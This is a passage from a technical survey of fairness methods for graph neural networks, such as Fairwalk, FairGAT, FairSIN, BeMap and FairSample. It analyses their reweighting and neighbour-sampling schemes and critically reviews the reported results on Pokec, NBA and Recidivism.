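Equal group weights appeared in random-walk methods before researchers used them in graph neural networks. These methods learn a representation for each node from the sequences of nodes that random walks visit. An ordinary walk moves to any neighbour with equal probability. Fairwalk, which Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2019, first picks one of the sensitive groups present among the neighbours, with equal probability, and then picks a neighbour at random within that group. If $g_i$ is the number of groups among $i$'s neighbours and $n_i(s_j)$ is the number of neighbours who share $j$'s group, the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

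$$P(i \to j) = \frac{1}{g_i \, n_i(s_j)} .$$

With two groups present, this is the scheme above without the node itself. Because $K$ rounds of linear averaging are equivalent to a $K$-step random walk, the arithmetic for the group means also applies here. Fairwalk has the same limitation, since a walk can't leave the group from a node with only same-group neighbours.

CrossWalk, by Khajehnejad and colleagues (2022), partly addresses this. It makes a random walk more likely to follow edges that cross between groups or lead towards the boundary between them. A walk that starts deep inside one group is therefore more likely to reach a node with neighbours in the other.

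*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) tested Fairwalk on predicting a number rather than a class, and measured fairness by the difference between the groups' average predictions. Compared with plain APPNP, Fairwalk reduced that difference from 0.091 to 0.055 on Pokec-z and from 0.152 to 0.100 on Pokec-n. But its average error was more than twice as large on both, at 0.48 and 0.47 against 0.20 for APPNP. Much of the extra error is probably unrelated to fairness, because Fairwalk learns only from the edges, while APPNP also uses each person's features.

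Later methods apply the idea inside the network. For example, *Fairness analysis of graph neural networks for behavioral user modeling* (Purificato, 2024) introduced FAME (Fairness-Aware MEssages), which modifies message passing during training.

### Attention with a fixed share for each group

Nothing stops an ordinary graph attention network from giving the other group almost no weight. In *FairGAT*, Kose and Shen fix the total for each group and let the network learn only how to divide it. If $e_{ij}$ is the learned score of neighbour $j$, the weights are

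$$\alpha_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha^{*}\,\dfrac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k:\,s_k \neq s_i}\exp(e_{ik})} & \text{if } s_j \neq s_i \\[2ex] (1-\alpha^{*})\,\dfrac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k:\,s_k = s_i}\exp(e_{ik})} & \text{if } s_j = s_i , \end{cases}$$

where the sums run over $i$'s neighbours. The other group's share is

$$\alpha^{*} = \min\!\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{1}{R_0+R_1}\Big),$$

and the researcher chooses the cap $\alpha_{\max}$. The second term in the brackets is the value of $w$ at which the factor $1-w(R_0+R_1)$ reaches zero. When every node has an other-group neighbour, it is one half. When few do, it is larger, so that those few nodes make up for the rest.

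The formula is of little use on the Pokec graphs. Yang and colleagues' counts imply that $R_0+R_1$ can barely exceed 1 in either graph, however the users with other-region friends are split between the two regions. The second term is therefore close to or above 1, so $\alpha^{*}$ equals the cap the researcher has chosen. For most of these users, closing the expected gap would require giving almost no weight to their own region, which the cap is meant to prevent.

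The rule has two further problems. When a node has only one other-group neighbour, that neighbour gets all of $\alpha^{*}$ regardless of its score, so the network can't learn to ignore an irrelevant neighbour when it has the most influence. For a node with no other-group neighbours, the weights as printed add up to $1-\alpha^{*}$ rather than 1, which would shrink the node's representation. The theorem behind the method assumes that such a node gives its own group a weight of 1.

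That theorem gives an upper bound on the gap between the groups after one layer, and the method is designed to reduce that bound. Besides the factor above, the bound includes the most that the matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, and terms for how far individuals deviate from their group's mean. So in addition to fixing the shares, FairGAT rescales each $W$ so that it can't stretch any vector (spectral normalisation) and multiplies the representations by a constant $\eta$.

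The bound itself explains little about real graphs, because it multiplies the allowances by $2\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes. For Pokec-z, this factor is about 520. The proof only needs the square root of the number of features rather than the number of nodes. Kariotakis and Konar derive a bound for the final predictions that doesn't grow with the size of the graph.

Over five random splits of the data, FairGAT reduced ΔSP from 3.6 to 2.6 points on Pokec-z and from 2.3 to 0.7 on Pokec-n, with accuracy no lower than GAT's. ΔEO fell from 4.3 to 1.6 on Pokec-z and from 3.6 to 1.2 on Pokec-n. On Recidivism, where about 46% of neighbours already come from the other group, ΔSP fell only from 8.1 to 7.4, well within the variation between runs. Computing the fixed shares added almost no time, and an epoch of training on Pokec-z took 0.31 seconds instead of 0.30.

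To find out which steps matter, *FairGAT* leaves out one at a time. These are the ΔSP values, in points with standard deviations.

| Version | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAT | 3.6 ± 2.6 | 2.3 ± 2.8 | 8.1 ± 1.7 |
| Without fixed shares | 5.6 ± 1.1 | 1.6 ± 1.1 | 7.9 ± 1.7 |
| Without spectral normalisation | 2.1 ± 1.5 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 8.1 ± 2.1 |
| Without scaling | 3.9 ± 2.8 | 4.4 ± 1.7 | 7.1 ± 2.2 |
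| All three steps | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 7.4 ± 1.8 |

Adding the fixed shares to the other two steps reduced ΔSP by 3 points on Pokec-z, which is the clearest evidence for them, and by less than one point on the other two graphs. Without scaling, combining the fixed shares with spectral normalisation gave a larger average gap than plain GAT on both Pokec graphs, so the shares don't guarantee an improvement. No run used the fixed shares alone.

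An independent test on link prediction was less favourable to FairGAT. Link prediction models estimate how likely two nodes are to have an edge, and the gap is the difference in average estimate between same-group and different-group pairs. Kariotakis and Konar found that FairGAT had a larger gap than APPNP on two citation networks, Cora (0.050 against 0.031) and Citeseer (0.027 against 0.014), and a smaller one on a third, Pubmed (0.066 against 0.081). The results show that a network with fixed shares can be less fair than an ordinary one without them, but they don't isolate the effect of the shares, because APPNP has no attention.

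### Extra weight, or an estimate of the missing neighbours

Yang and colleagues start with an even simpler rule, which they call FairSIN-G. Before training, they replace the 1 in the adjacency matrix with $1+\delta$ for every edge between groups and leave same-group edges at 1.

A single value of $\delta$ can't balance every neighbourhood. A node with 19 neighbours from its own group and one from the other would need $\delta = 18$ to balance them. Yang and colleagues searched values between 0 and 10, and even 10 would raise the lone neighbour's share only to 37%. But for a node with ten neighbours from each group, $\delta = 1$ would already give the other group two thirds of the weight. Reweighting doesn't help nodes that have no neighbours from the other group.

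Their second version, FairSIN-F, is an attempt to help those nodes. Let $x_i^{\text{diff}}$ be the average features of $i$'s other-group neighbours. Yang and colleagues train a small network $f$, which sees only a node's own features, to predict this average for the nodes that have such neighbours. They then apply it to every node and replace the features by

$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \delta\, f(x_i)$$

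before any aggregation takes place. A person with no friends in the other region thus gets an estimate of what such friends would be like.

If the exact average replaced the estimate, and only node $i$'s own contribution changed, this would be the same as giving other-group neighbours extra weight. Suppose that $i$ has $b$ of them and that aggregation is a simple sum. Adding $\delta x_i^{\text{diff}}$ gives

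$$x_i + \sum_{\text{same}} x_j + \sum_{\text{other}} x_j + \delta\, x_i^{\text{diff}} \;=\; x_i + \sum_{\text{same}} x_j + \Big(1+\frac{\delta}{b}\Big)\sum_{\text{other}} x_j .$$

This is identical to FairSIN-G when a node has one neighbour from the other group. When a node has several, the total extra weight stays at $\delta$, whereas in FairSIN-G it grows with the number of such neighbours.

FairSIN-F goes further by changing every node's features before aggregation, so node $i$ also receives $\delta x_j^{\text{diff}}$ from each neighbour $j$. If $j$ belongs to $i$'s own group, this term adds features from people in the other group who are two steps away. If $j$ belongs to the other group, it adds features from people in $i$'s own group, which works against the correction.

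If the averages are exact and other-group neighbours are typical of their group, the gap between the group means becomes $(1-\delta)(\mu_A-\mu_B)$ before aggregation. It closes at $\delta=1$ and reverses for larger $\delta$. Using the estimate $f$ instead of exact averages can give quite different results. In the six-node graph, node 3 has the value 7 and an other-group neighbour with the value 3, while node 4 has the value 3 and an other-group neighbour with the value 7. The straight line through these two cases is $f(x)=10-x$. With $\delta=1$, every node in the graph then gets the value 10, which removes the gap along with all the other information in the feature.

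The opposite problem arises if the features reveal little about group membership. In the example with group means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, $x$ barely indicates a person's group, so the best prediction $f$ can make is close to $-0.01x$. Adding it at $\delta=1$ multiplies everyone's value by 0.99, which leaves the groups as easy to separate as before. FairSIN-F works only if the features identify the group well enough for $f$ to predict the other group's average and contain enough other information to be useful afterwards.

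The full FairSIN method applies the correction at every layer and adds adversarial training against a discriminator, a network trained to predict the group from the final representation. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP for a GCN backbone, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations for ΔSP.

| Version | Recidivism | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 87.55 / 6.85 ± 0.47 | 68.55 / 3.75 ± 0.94 | 66.78 / 3.95 ± 1.03 |
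| FairSIN-G | 85.57 / 6.57 ± 0.29 | 68.22 / 2.56 ± 0.60 | 65.73 / 3.53 ± 1.20 |
| FairSIN-F | 87.61 / 5.54 ± 0.40 | 67.96 / 1.16 ± 0.90 | 66.38 / 2.53 ± 0.97 |
| Correction at every layer | 87.40 / 5.65 ± 0.40 | 68.74 / 2.22 ± 1.47 | 66.42 / 2.73 ± 1.08 |
| Discriminator only | 87.26 / 5.93 ± 0.04 | 68.35 / 2.51 ± 1.99 | 65.87 / 1.98 ± 1.01 |
| Full FairSIN | 87.67 / 4.56 ± 0.75 | 69.34 / 0.57 ± 0.19 | 67.76 / 1.49 ± 0.74 |

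Yang and colleagues ran the same tests with GraphSAGE and GIN, a network that adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them. FairSIN-G had a smaller average ΔSP than the plain network in seven of the nine combinations of graph and backbone. The clearest failure was GraphSAGE on Recidivism, where ΔSP rose from 1.1 to 4.0 points, possibly because Recidivism's neighbourhoods are already nearly balanced, so extra weight for the other group can overshoot.

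FairSIN-F had a smaller ΔSP than both the plain network and FairSIN-G in all nine combinations, and its accuracy was never more than 0.6 points below the plain network's. This fits the idea that Pokec has too few edges between groups for reweighting to be effective. But FairSIN-F also did better on Recidivism, where nearly everyone has other-group neighbours, so a shortage of these edges can't fully explain the results.

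Yang and colleagues describe the correction as the most important part of their design, but the evidence for this is mixed. The correction alone gave a smaller ΔSP than the discriminator alone in six of the nine combinations, and a larger one in the other three. On Pokec-n with GCN, ΔSP was over 2 points with either one alone and 0.6 with both.

The effect of $\delta$ also differs from what the theory predicts. With GCN on the Pokec graphs, Yang and colleagues found the best compromise between accuracy and fairness at $\delta=1$, as the formula suggests. But fairness kept improving up to $\delta=10$, where the formula predicts a gap nine times as large as the original and in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the small number of other-group neighbours in those graphs.

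### Offsetting compared with dropping and masking

Yang and colleagues favour adding information, arguing that methods that remove it, by dropping edges or masking features, also lose information useful for prediction. Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same argument in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* and present a direct comparison on Pokec-n with a GCN backbone.

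| Strategy | ΔSP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 ± 0.9 | 68.6 ± 0.5 |
| Edge dropping | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 67.2 ± 0.5 |
| Feature masking | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Offsetting | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 69.1 ± 0.6 |

Offsetting scores best on both measures, but the table doesn't compare the three strategies on their own. Its last three rows are identical to the results of three complete methods in the paper's main experiment. The edge-dropping row is NIFTY, which also perturbs features and trains the network to give similar outputs when the sensitive attribute changes. The feature-masking row is FairVGNN, which includes adversarial training. The offsetting row is Wo and colleagues' own method, Fair-ICD, which also has a discriminator. The figures for the plain GCN, NIFTY and FairVGNN match those in Yang and colleagues' paper exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests that Wo and colleagues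 copied them rather than rerunning the methods.

The ranking also depends on the backbone. With GraphSAGE, FairVGNN had a ΔSP of 1.12 and Fair-ICD 1.22, although Fair-ICD was 0.8 points more accurate. NIFTY, which came second with GCN, came last with a ΔSP of 3.84, compared with 3.09 for the plain network.

Fair-ICD offsets bias by replacing neighbours. It keeps each edge to a neighbour from the other group. For each same-group neighbour, it searches the nodes with the most similar features for one from the other group and links to that node instead. A small network then learns to predict the average features of the new neighbourhood from a node's own features, and Fair-ICD adds this prediction to the node's original features, much as FairSIN-F does. In Pokec-n, the replacements raise the average number of other-group neighbours from 0.73 to 8.13 out of 16.53, and reduce the number of users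 with no such neighbours from 46,134 to 8,183.

Fair-ICD makes the neighbour counts almost perfectly balanced, but it chooses replacements whose features are close to those of the neighbours they replace. Aggregation uses only the features, so if the match is close, the average barely changes. Cong and colleagues' formula for the gap assumes that other-group neighbours are, on average, typical of their group, whereas Fair-ICD selects the least typical ones. The new counts therefore overstate the change in aggregation. The discriminator may account for a good part of the improvement, but Wo and colleagues give no results without it.

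### A weight that strengthens segregation

One recent method changes the weights in the opposite direction. Park and Lim (2025), in *FnRGNN*, study regression, where the network predicts a number for each node, and set the weight of an edge to

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)\cdot \exp\big(-\gamma\, \mathbb{1}[s_i \neq s_j]\big).$$

The first factor measures how similar two people's features are. The second is 1 for people in the same group and $e^{-\gamma}$ for people in different groups, so any positive $\gamma$ makes other-group neighbours count for less. With $\gamma=1$ and equal similarities, the lone other-group neighbour's share of the total weight in the 19-to-1 example would fall from 5% to 1.9%.

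The formula does not appear to contain a sign error, because Park and Lim also describe the second factor in the text as a penalty that reduces the weights of cross-group edges. They say that this mitigates bias. By the gap formula, the penalty should increase bias on a segregated graph, because giving less weight to neighbours from the other group keeps the group means further apart. On their version of Pokec-n, the sensitive attribute is gender and just over half of friendships cross between groups, so a slight reduction in cross-group weights could improve the balance there. Lu and colleagues' SF-GNN also lowers some edge weights, but it belongs with the methods that remove edges.

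FnRGNN can still produce similar predictions for both groups because its training loss has two further penalties, one on differences between the groups' representations and one on differences between their predictions, including the difference in means. On Pokec-z, Kariotakis and Konar found a difference in means of only 0.004 for FnRGNN, compared with 0.091 for APPNP, but FnRGNN's loss directly penalises this difference. FnRGNN had a higher average error, at 0.249 against 0.199 for APPNP.

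Park and Lim also trained a version without the edge weights. They measured accuracy by mean squared error and unfairness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one group's predictions would have to move to match the distribution of the other's.

| Graph | Error without edge weights | Error with | Distance without edge weights | Distance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.465 | 0.062 | 0.0053 | 0.0055 |
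| Pokec-n | 0.442 | 0.051 | 0.0123 | 0.0018 |
| NBA | 0.579 | 0.150 | 0.0321 | 0.0070 |
| German | 0.865 | 0.699 | 0.0284 | 0.0217 |

The weights reduced the error on all four graphs and the distance on three. On Pokec-z, the most segregated of the four, the distance stayed about the same. But this test removes both factors at once, and the similarity factor could easily explain the gains in accuracy, since it makes each person's average draw more on people like them. To test the group factor, Park and Lim would have to set $\gamma$ to zero and keep the similarities.

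Another part of the same experiment looks unreliable. The version that matches only the average predictions has the same results as the baseline GCN with mean matching on every graph except NBA, where the errors are 0.1641 and 1.6414. The row for this version seems to describe the baseline instead, with a misplaced decimal point. FnRGNN's low gaps are therefore evidence that penalties in the loss can outweigh the effect of the edge weights, but they give no reason to weaken edges between groups.

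## Sampling a balanced neighbourhood

Another way to balance a neighbourhood is to average over only a subset of each node's neighbours, chosen so that both groups are equally represented. The network draws new subsets as training goes on. BeMap, by Lin and colleagues, ignores edges until the groups are equal in number. FairSample, by Cong and colleagues, first adds edges between groups and then learns which neighbours to draw.

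### The two aims of BeMap

Lin and colleagues want averaging to achieve two things. The bias residuals, the part of each representation responsible for biased predictions, should centre on the same point in both groups, and each person's residual should move closer to that point. As explained earlier, neighbourhoods with identical group shares achieve the first aim. If the shares are $r_0$ and $r_1$ and the groups' original centres are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the shared centre is

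$$\bar\mu = r_0\,\mu_0 + r_1\,\mu_1 ,$$

and BeMap sets both shares to one half.

The second aim only makes sense once the first is met, because shrinking the spread around different means would make the groups easier to tell apart.

For the second aim, the theorem requires at least four nodes in each balanced neighbourhood. The proof shows that averaging over $m$ nodes multiplies the squared distance to the centre by at most $2/m$, which is below one when $m$ is greater than 2. A balanced neighbourhood has an even number of nodes, so the smallest that qualifies has four. The four-node requirement is stricter than necessary, because the proof already assumes that neighbours are independent. Under that assumption, averaging multiplies the variance by $1/m$, so two nodes would be enough.

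### Which neighbours BeMap keeps

If a node has neighbours from both groups, BeMap keeps every node from the group with fewer members in the neighbourhood and samples the other group down to the same number. It always keeps the node itself.

To decide whom to keep, BeMap counts how many members of each group lie within $L$ hops of every node $j$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Call these counts $\tilde N_0(j)$ and $\tilde N_1(j)$. The balance score and the probability that node $i$ draws neighbour $j$ are

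$$\text{balance}_j = \frac{1}{|\tilde N_0(j)-\tilde N_1(j)|+\delta}, \qquad P(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{balance}_j}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \text{balance}_k} .$$

The constant $\delta$, set to 1, prevents division by zero. In a two-layer network, a neighbour's own contacts also influence node $i$, so a same-group neighbour with mixed contacts can bring in some information from the other group.

When all of a node's neighbours belong to its own group, BeMap can't balance them, so it samples a quarter of them or four, whichever is larger. A person with 40 same-group neighbours would average over ten of them and themselves. Averaging over fewer people doesn't change the gap between the group means, but it preserves more of the variation between individuals. In the earlier example with group means of +0.1 and −0.1, averaging over 11 people instead of 41 would lower ΔSP from 48 points to 26. The extra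 noise also makes the label harder to predict.

BeMap computes the scores once, before training, and draws a new graph at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data). All layers use that graph throughout the epoch.

### One neighbourhood by hand

Suppose node $i$ belongs to group A, has the value 8, and has four neighbours from group A and two from group B.

| Neighbour | Value | Difference between group counts within two hops | Balance score | Chance of staying |
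|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 6 | 9 | 0.1 | 10% |
| a2 | 7 | 4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| a3 | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| a4 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| b1 | 2 | not needed | not needed | 100% |
| b2 | 1 | not needed | not needed | 100% |

Counting $i$ itself, the neighbourhood has five people from A and two from B. BeMap keeps $i$, b1, b2 and one of the four A neighbours. The new value is 4.25, 4.5, 5 or 4, depending on which A neighbour it draws, and averages 4.3 over many epochs. A plain average over all seven people would be 5.4, and fixed equal group weights would give 4.25.

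If we remove b2, a balanced neighbourhood can contain only $i$ and b1, because $i$ takes the only place for group A. BeMap then ignores a1 to a4 in every epoch, so the balance scores and the resampling have no effect. This must happen often in the Pokec graphs, where even users with neighbours from the other region have few of them.

In a segregated graph, balanced samples also tend to be larger for members of the smaller group. Every edge between groups has one end in each, so these members have more other-group neighbours on average, about 1.8 times as many with the 64-to-36 split in Pokec-z. The averages over their sampled neighbours therefore vary less than those for the larger group, and this difference can itself create a statistical parity gap.

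### BeMap's results

Lin and colleagues use a version of Pokec-z with 5,631 users and 6.4 neighbours per user, much smaller than the original graph. They train on half the nodes. The table gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO, in that order, for a plain GCN and for BeMap with row and symmetric normalisation.

| Graph | GCN | BeMap, row | BeMap, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.6 / 8.9 / 7.8 | 68.9 / 0.7 / 1.6 | 68.9 / 1.5 / 1.0 |
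| Pokec-n | 68.4 / 6.8 / 9.6 | 68.4 / 5.6 / 6.1 | 69.1 / 5.5 / 8.0 |
| NBA | 72.2 / 4.0 / 13.1 | 67.8 / 3.9 / 4.1 | 65.4 / 3.5 / 3.8 |
| Recidivism | 85.9 / 8.5 / 5.8 | 77.6 / 2.9 / 2.1 | 77.7 / 1.8 / 2.7 |
| Credit | 75.8 / 17.9 / 15.4 | 71.5 / 10.5 / 10.9 | 72.6 / 10.7 / 8.4 |

Pokec-z is the clear success, with ΔSP falling almost to zero and accuracy dropping by 1.7 points. On Pokec-n, ΔSP fell by only 1.2 points with row normalisation, less than the standard deviation of 2.7. Nothing in the theory predicts such a difference between the two datasets, which come from the same social network, have the same task and were about equally segregated in their original form.

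On NBA, BeMap reduced ΔEO by about nine points but barely changed ΔSP. The adversarial method FairGNN did nearly as well on fairness, with a ΔSP of 4.0 and a ΔEO of 4.9. Its accuracy was 72.4%, no lower than GCN's.

Balancing does not easily explain the Recidivism results. The dataset's edges are almost independent of race, and if a neighbourhood of 36 people is split at random between two equal groups, the group counts differ by about five on average. BeMap should therefore leave out only about five people per neighbourhood. Yet accuracy fell by eight points, and with a GAT backbone it fell from 88.7% to 71.8%. Some of the fairness improvement may come from the weaker predictions, since a model that captures less of the label also captures less of any difference in labels between groups.

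### Testing the balance score

To test whether the balance score matters, Lin and colleagues replaced it with two other rules. Uniform sampling gives all neighbours the same probability, and degree-based sampling uses a probability proportional to $d_j^{0.75}$, which favours well-connected neighbours. The table again gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO.

| Graph | Uniform | Degree-based | Balance-aware |
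|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 69.7 / 5.0 / 2.9 | 70.0 / 5.9 / 3.4 | 68.9 / 1.5 / 1.0 |
| NBA | 72.7 / 3.7 / 12.0 | 71.6 / 4.3 / 14.9 | 65.4 / 3.5 / 3.8 |
| Recidivism | 81.8 / 4.4 / 3.3 | 85.1 / 6.1 / 2.8 | 77.7 / 1.8 / 2.7 |
| Credit | 75.0 / 14.3 / 11.7 | 75.8 / 15.5 / 12.6 | 72.6 / 10.7 / 8.4 |

Balance-aware sampling had the smallest ΔSP and the lowest accuracy on every graph. On all graphs but NBA, the three rules rank in the same order by ΔSP as by accuracy. The score seems to trade accuracy for fairness, and the trade-off is good on Pokec-z but much worse on the other graphs.

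On NBA, the change in ΔSP from 3.70 to 3.54 is negligible next to standard deviations of about 1. ΔEO fell from 12.0 to 3.8, but accuracy dropped by 7.3 points. The AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, was almost the same with uniform sampling (78.5%) and the balance score (78.8%). The model therefore ranked players about as well as before, but its cut-off separated positives from negatives less accurately.

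A misplaced cut-off alone can reduce ΔEO. If a model labels nearly everyone positive, it finds nearly all the true positives in both groups, and the gap closes. Moving the cut-off of the uniformly sampled model until its accuracy also fell to 65% would show whether the balance score contributed anything more. The test set is also tiny, with only 78 players (a quarter of the 313). Perhaps ten of them are truly positive members of the smaller group, so a single player can change ΔEO by about ten points in one run.

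The score may not work by finding mixed surroundings. It uses the absolute difference between the counts, so a neighbour with 100 people from one group and 90 from the other within two hops scores 1/11, the same as a neighbour with ten from one group and none from the other. In a segregated graph, the score will mostly favour people with few contacts, which may be why it works. The results for degree-based sampling fit this explanation, because favouring well-connected neighbours raised ΔSP above its level under uniform sampling on all four graphs. A run that favours poorly connected neighbours and ignores group membership would show whether the explanation is right.

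The four-point difference in accuracy on Recidivism is also hard to explain if the uniform version equalises the group counts too, because the two versions should then differ only in which five or so people they leave out of a typical neighbourhood. Either the uniform version doesn't balance the groups, or BeMap's samples are much smaller than the published algorithm implies.

### FairSample adds edges before sampling

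FairSample, by Cong and colleagues, starts with the nodes BeMap can't help, those with few or no neighbours from the other group. For each node with a known label, it finds nodes within two hops that have the same label but belong to the other group, and connects the node to up to $m$ of them, chosen at random. The label condition is meant to protect accuracy, since averaging over neighbours with the same label makes that label easier to predict.

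With only 500 labelled users in a Pokec graph, this rule would add very few edges. FairSample therefore trains an ordinary GCN to predict the missing labels and treats predictions with confidence above 80% as labels, called pseudo-labels.

If all six nodes in the earlier graph had the same label, FairSample could add the edges 1–4, 2–4, 3–5 and 3–6. Every node would then have at least one neighbour from the other group. One round of plain averaging would leave a gap of 1.56 between the group means, compared with 4.33 without the new edges. But a node whose neighbours and neighbours' neighbours all belong to its own group would get no new neighbours.

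### Drawing neighbours by similarity and group

FairSample next draws $k$ neighbours for each node, giving each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ a score that combines two terms:

$$q(j \mid i) = a_1\,(x_i W_s)\cdot(x_j W_s) + a_2\,\frac{1}{n_i(s_j)} , \qquad P(j \mid i) = \frac{q(j \mid i)}{\sum_{v \in N(i)} q(v \mid i)} .$$

The first term favours neighbours whose features are similar to $i$'s after a learned matrix $W_s$ transforms them. The second term divides by $n_i(s_j)$, the number of $i$'s neighbours in $j$'s group. On its own, the second term would give each group present the same total probability. This is stratified sampling, the rule Fairwalk uses. The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ are also learned and are shared by all nodes.

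FairSample draws neighbours with replacement and then discards duplicates, which undoes much of this balance. Suppose a node has 18 same-group neighbours and one from the other group, and the sampler uses only the second term. Of 20 draws, about ten pick the one other-group neighbour, which then counts once. The other ten or so pick about eight different same-group neighbours. Counting the node itself, the other group's share is about 10%, compared with 5% under plain averaging and a balanced share of 50%. If FairSample first added ten other-group neighbours, the share would be about 43%. Stratification therefore needs plenty of other-group neighbours to work.

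Ordinary gradients can't pass through the sampling step, because each neighbour is either drawn or not. Cong and colleagues therefore train the sampler with a reinforcement learning technique that estimates how each sampled neighbour affected the loss and makes helpful draws more likely. The loss includes a parity penalty on the groups' average predicted probabilities, with a weight of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10.

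Nothing forces the sampler to keep its samples balanced. It can reduce $a_2$ if similar neighbours lower the loss more. If the penalty's weight is zero, the loss contains only prediction errors.

### FairSample against simpler samplers

Cong and colleagues compared FairSample with GraphSAGE, which samples uniformly; a stratified version of GraphSAGE; and PASS, which learns to sample for accuracy alone. They also trained a network without edges. All of these could use the same parity penalty. The table gives accuracy and ΔSP, averaged over five random splits. For Pokec, the sensitive attribute is in brackets.

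| Graph | No edges | Uniform | Stratified | PASS | FairSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 66.8 / 13.4 | 62.0 / 7.7 | 56.2 / 8.6 | 66.1 / 6.5 | 67.8 / 6.2 |
| Pokec-n (region) | 64.3 / 2.0 | 67.7 / 1.1 | 66.3 / 1.4 | 67.3 / 1.1 | 67.4 / 0.9 |
| Pokec-z (region) | 66.6 / 3.0 | 68.0 / 2.1 | 67.5 / 2.3 | 67.6 / 1.5 | 67.7 / 1.1 |
| Pokec-n (gender) | 63.8 / 4.9 | 67.0 / 7.5 | 65.5 / 11.0 | 67.0 / 10.7 | 67.2 / 4.7 |
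| Pokec-z (gender) | 65.4 / 2.9 | 66.5 / 1.7 | 65.7 / 3.0 | 67.1 / 2.2 | 67.1 / 1.4 |

FairSample had the smallest average ΔSP on all five, with accuracy close to the best sampler's. However, the margins on the region tasks were small, and on NBA its standard deviation of 6.9 points was larger than the gap.

Stratified sampling did worse than uniform sampling on every row, in both accuracy and ΔSP. This is the most direct test of simply balancing the draws, and it counts against the idea. Most Pokec users have no neighbours from the other group to draw when the attribute is region, and the neighbourhoods are already close to balanced when it is gender.

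The largest margin, on Pokec-n with gender, probably has little to do with sampling. The figures for stratified GraphSAGE and PASS are identical to those from a separate experiment without the penalty, so tuning had apparently set the penalty's weight to zero for both. Without the penalty, FairSample's ΔSP was 10.0 points, compared with 10.7 for PASS and 11.0 for stratified GraphSAGE.

The selection rule could explain this. For each method, Cong and colleagues chose the fairest setting that reached 95% of the best validation accuracy of any method. If no setting qualified, they chose the most accurate one, which will often be the one without a penalty. The rule can therefore compare the fairest setting of one method with the most accurate setting of another.

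FairSample was also tested on a LinkedIn graph of 40,000 alumni of one US university, with about six million connections. The sensitive attribute is high or low seniority, and the task is to predict whether someone is suited to work in hospitals and health care. The published figures give only differences from FairSample, so FairSample's own ΔSP is unknown. Stratified GraphSAGE was 7.1 points less accurate and had a ΔSP 1.9 points larger. PASS was almost as accurate as FairSample, with a ΔSP 2.0 points larger.

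The next table shows accuracy and ΔSP when Cong and colleagues left out one part of FairSample at a time. For LinkedIn, it shows the differences from the full method instead.

| Graph | Full method | No added edges | Uniform sampling | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67.8 / 6.2 | 66.8 / 5.1 | 65.6 / 8.3 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| Pokec-n (region) | 67.4 / 0.9 | 67.4 / 0.9 | 67.7 / 1.1 | 68.0 / 1.0 |
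| Pokec-z (region) | 67.7 / 1.1 | 67.5 / 1.5 | 68.0 / 2.1 | 68.1 / 5.5 |
| Pokec-n (gender) | 67.2 / 4.7 | 67.2 / 4.7 | 67.0 / 7.5 | 67.5 / 10.0 |
| Pokec-z (gender) | 67.1 / 1.4 | 66.9 / 1.7 | 66.4 / 2.4 | 67.6 / 1.6 |
| LinkedIn | 0 / 0 | −0.3 / +0.2 | −7.2 / +4.9 | −0.1 / +0.9 |

The added edges reduced ΔSP by at most 0.4 points and increased it on NBA. On both Pokec-n tasks, the results are the same with and without them, probably because tuning set the number of added edges to zero, which was one of the options. Most of the reduction in ΔSP on Pokec-z with region and on Pokec-n with gender came from the penalty.

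The learned sampler mattered most on LinkedIn, where people have 300 connections on average and the network draws only six. The choice of neighbours matters less on Pokec, where the network makes 20 draws from an average of 22 to 26 neighbours. PASS also reached nearly full accuracy on LinkedIn, so the accuracy gain seems to come from learning which neighbours are informative rather than from balancing groups.

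The column for uniform sampling is less informative than it looks because many of its results repeat those of GraphSAGE. They match GraphSAGE with the penalty on four of the six graphs, and GraphSAGE without the penalty on Pokec-z with gender, even though the uniform sampling version was meant to keep the added edges.

FairSample takes little compute to run. Training on Pokec-z with gender as the sensitive attribute took 32.3 seconds, compared with 21.6 for uniform and 21.1 for stratified GraphSAGE, and used 3% more GPU memory. EDITS and FairAdj, which learn a separate parameter for every edge, ran out of memory on all the graphs except NBA.

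### People with no other-group neighbours

For people whose neighbours all belong to their own group, BeMap averages over fewer of those neighbours to preserve individual variation, while FairSample adds new ones. Cong and colleagues found that FairSample's ΔSP on Pokec-z fell as they sampled more neighbours per node, once the model was accurate enough to be useful. This doesn't refute BeMap's rule, because FairSample's added edges and parity penalty can change the effect of sample size. But Lin and colleagues didn't test their rule separately, even though it probably applies to most users in their Pokec graphs.

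### Variation between epochs and at prediction time

In BeMap, a person with one other-group neighbour and any number of same-group ones has the same two-person neighbourhood every epoch. People with larger balanced samples see more change between epochs. Lin and colleagues credit this variation with preventing overfitting, much as training on altered copies of the data would, but they don't compare it with a version that keeps one balanced sample throughout training. FairSample draws a separate sample for each node it makes a prediction for, so the same person can have different neighbours in different calculations within one epoch.

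Sampling neighbours at random may help individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. In *Analyzing the Effect of Sampling in GNNs on Individual Fairness*, Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi (2022) compared GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours, with a GCN that used the whole graph. On two datasets, GraphSAGE was better at keeping the items that were most similar before training close together in the learned representations, at comparable accuracy. The two networks also average differently, so sampling may not be the only cause.

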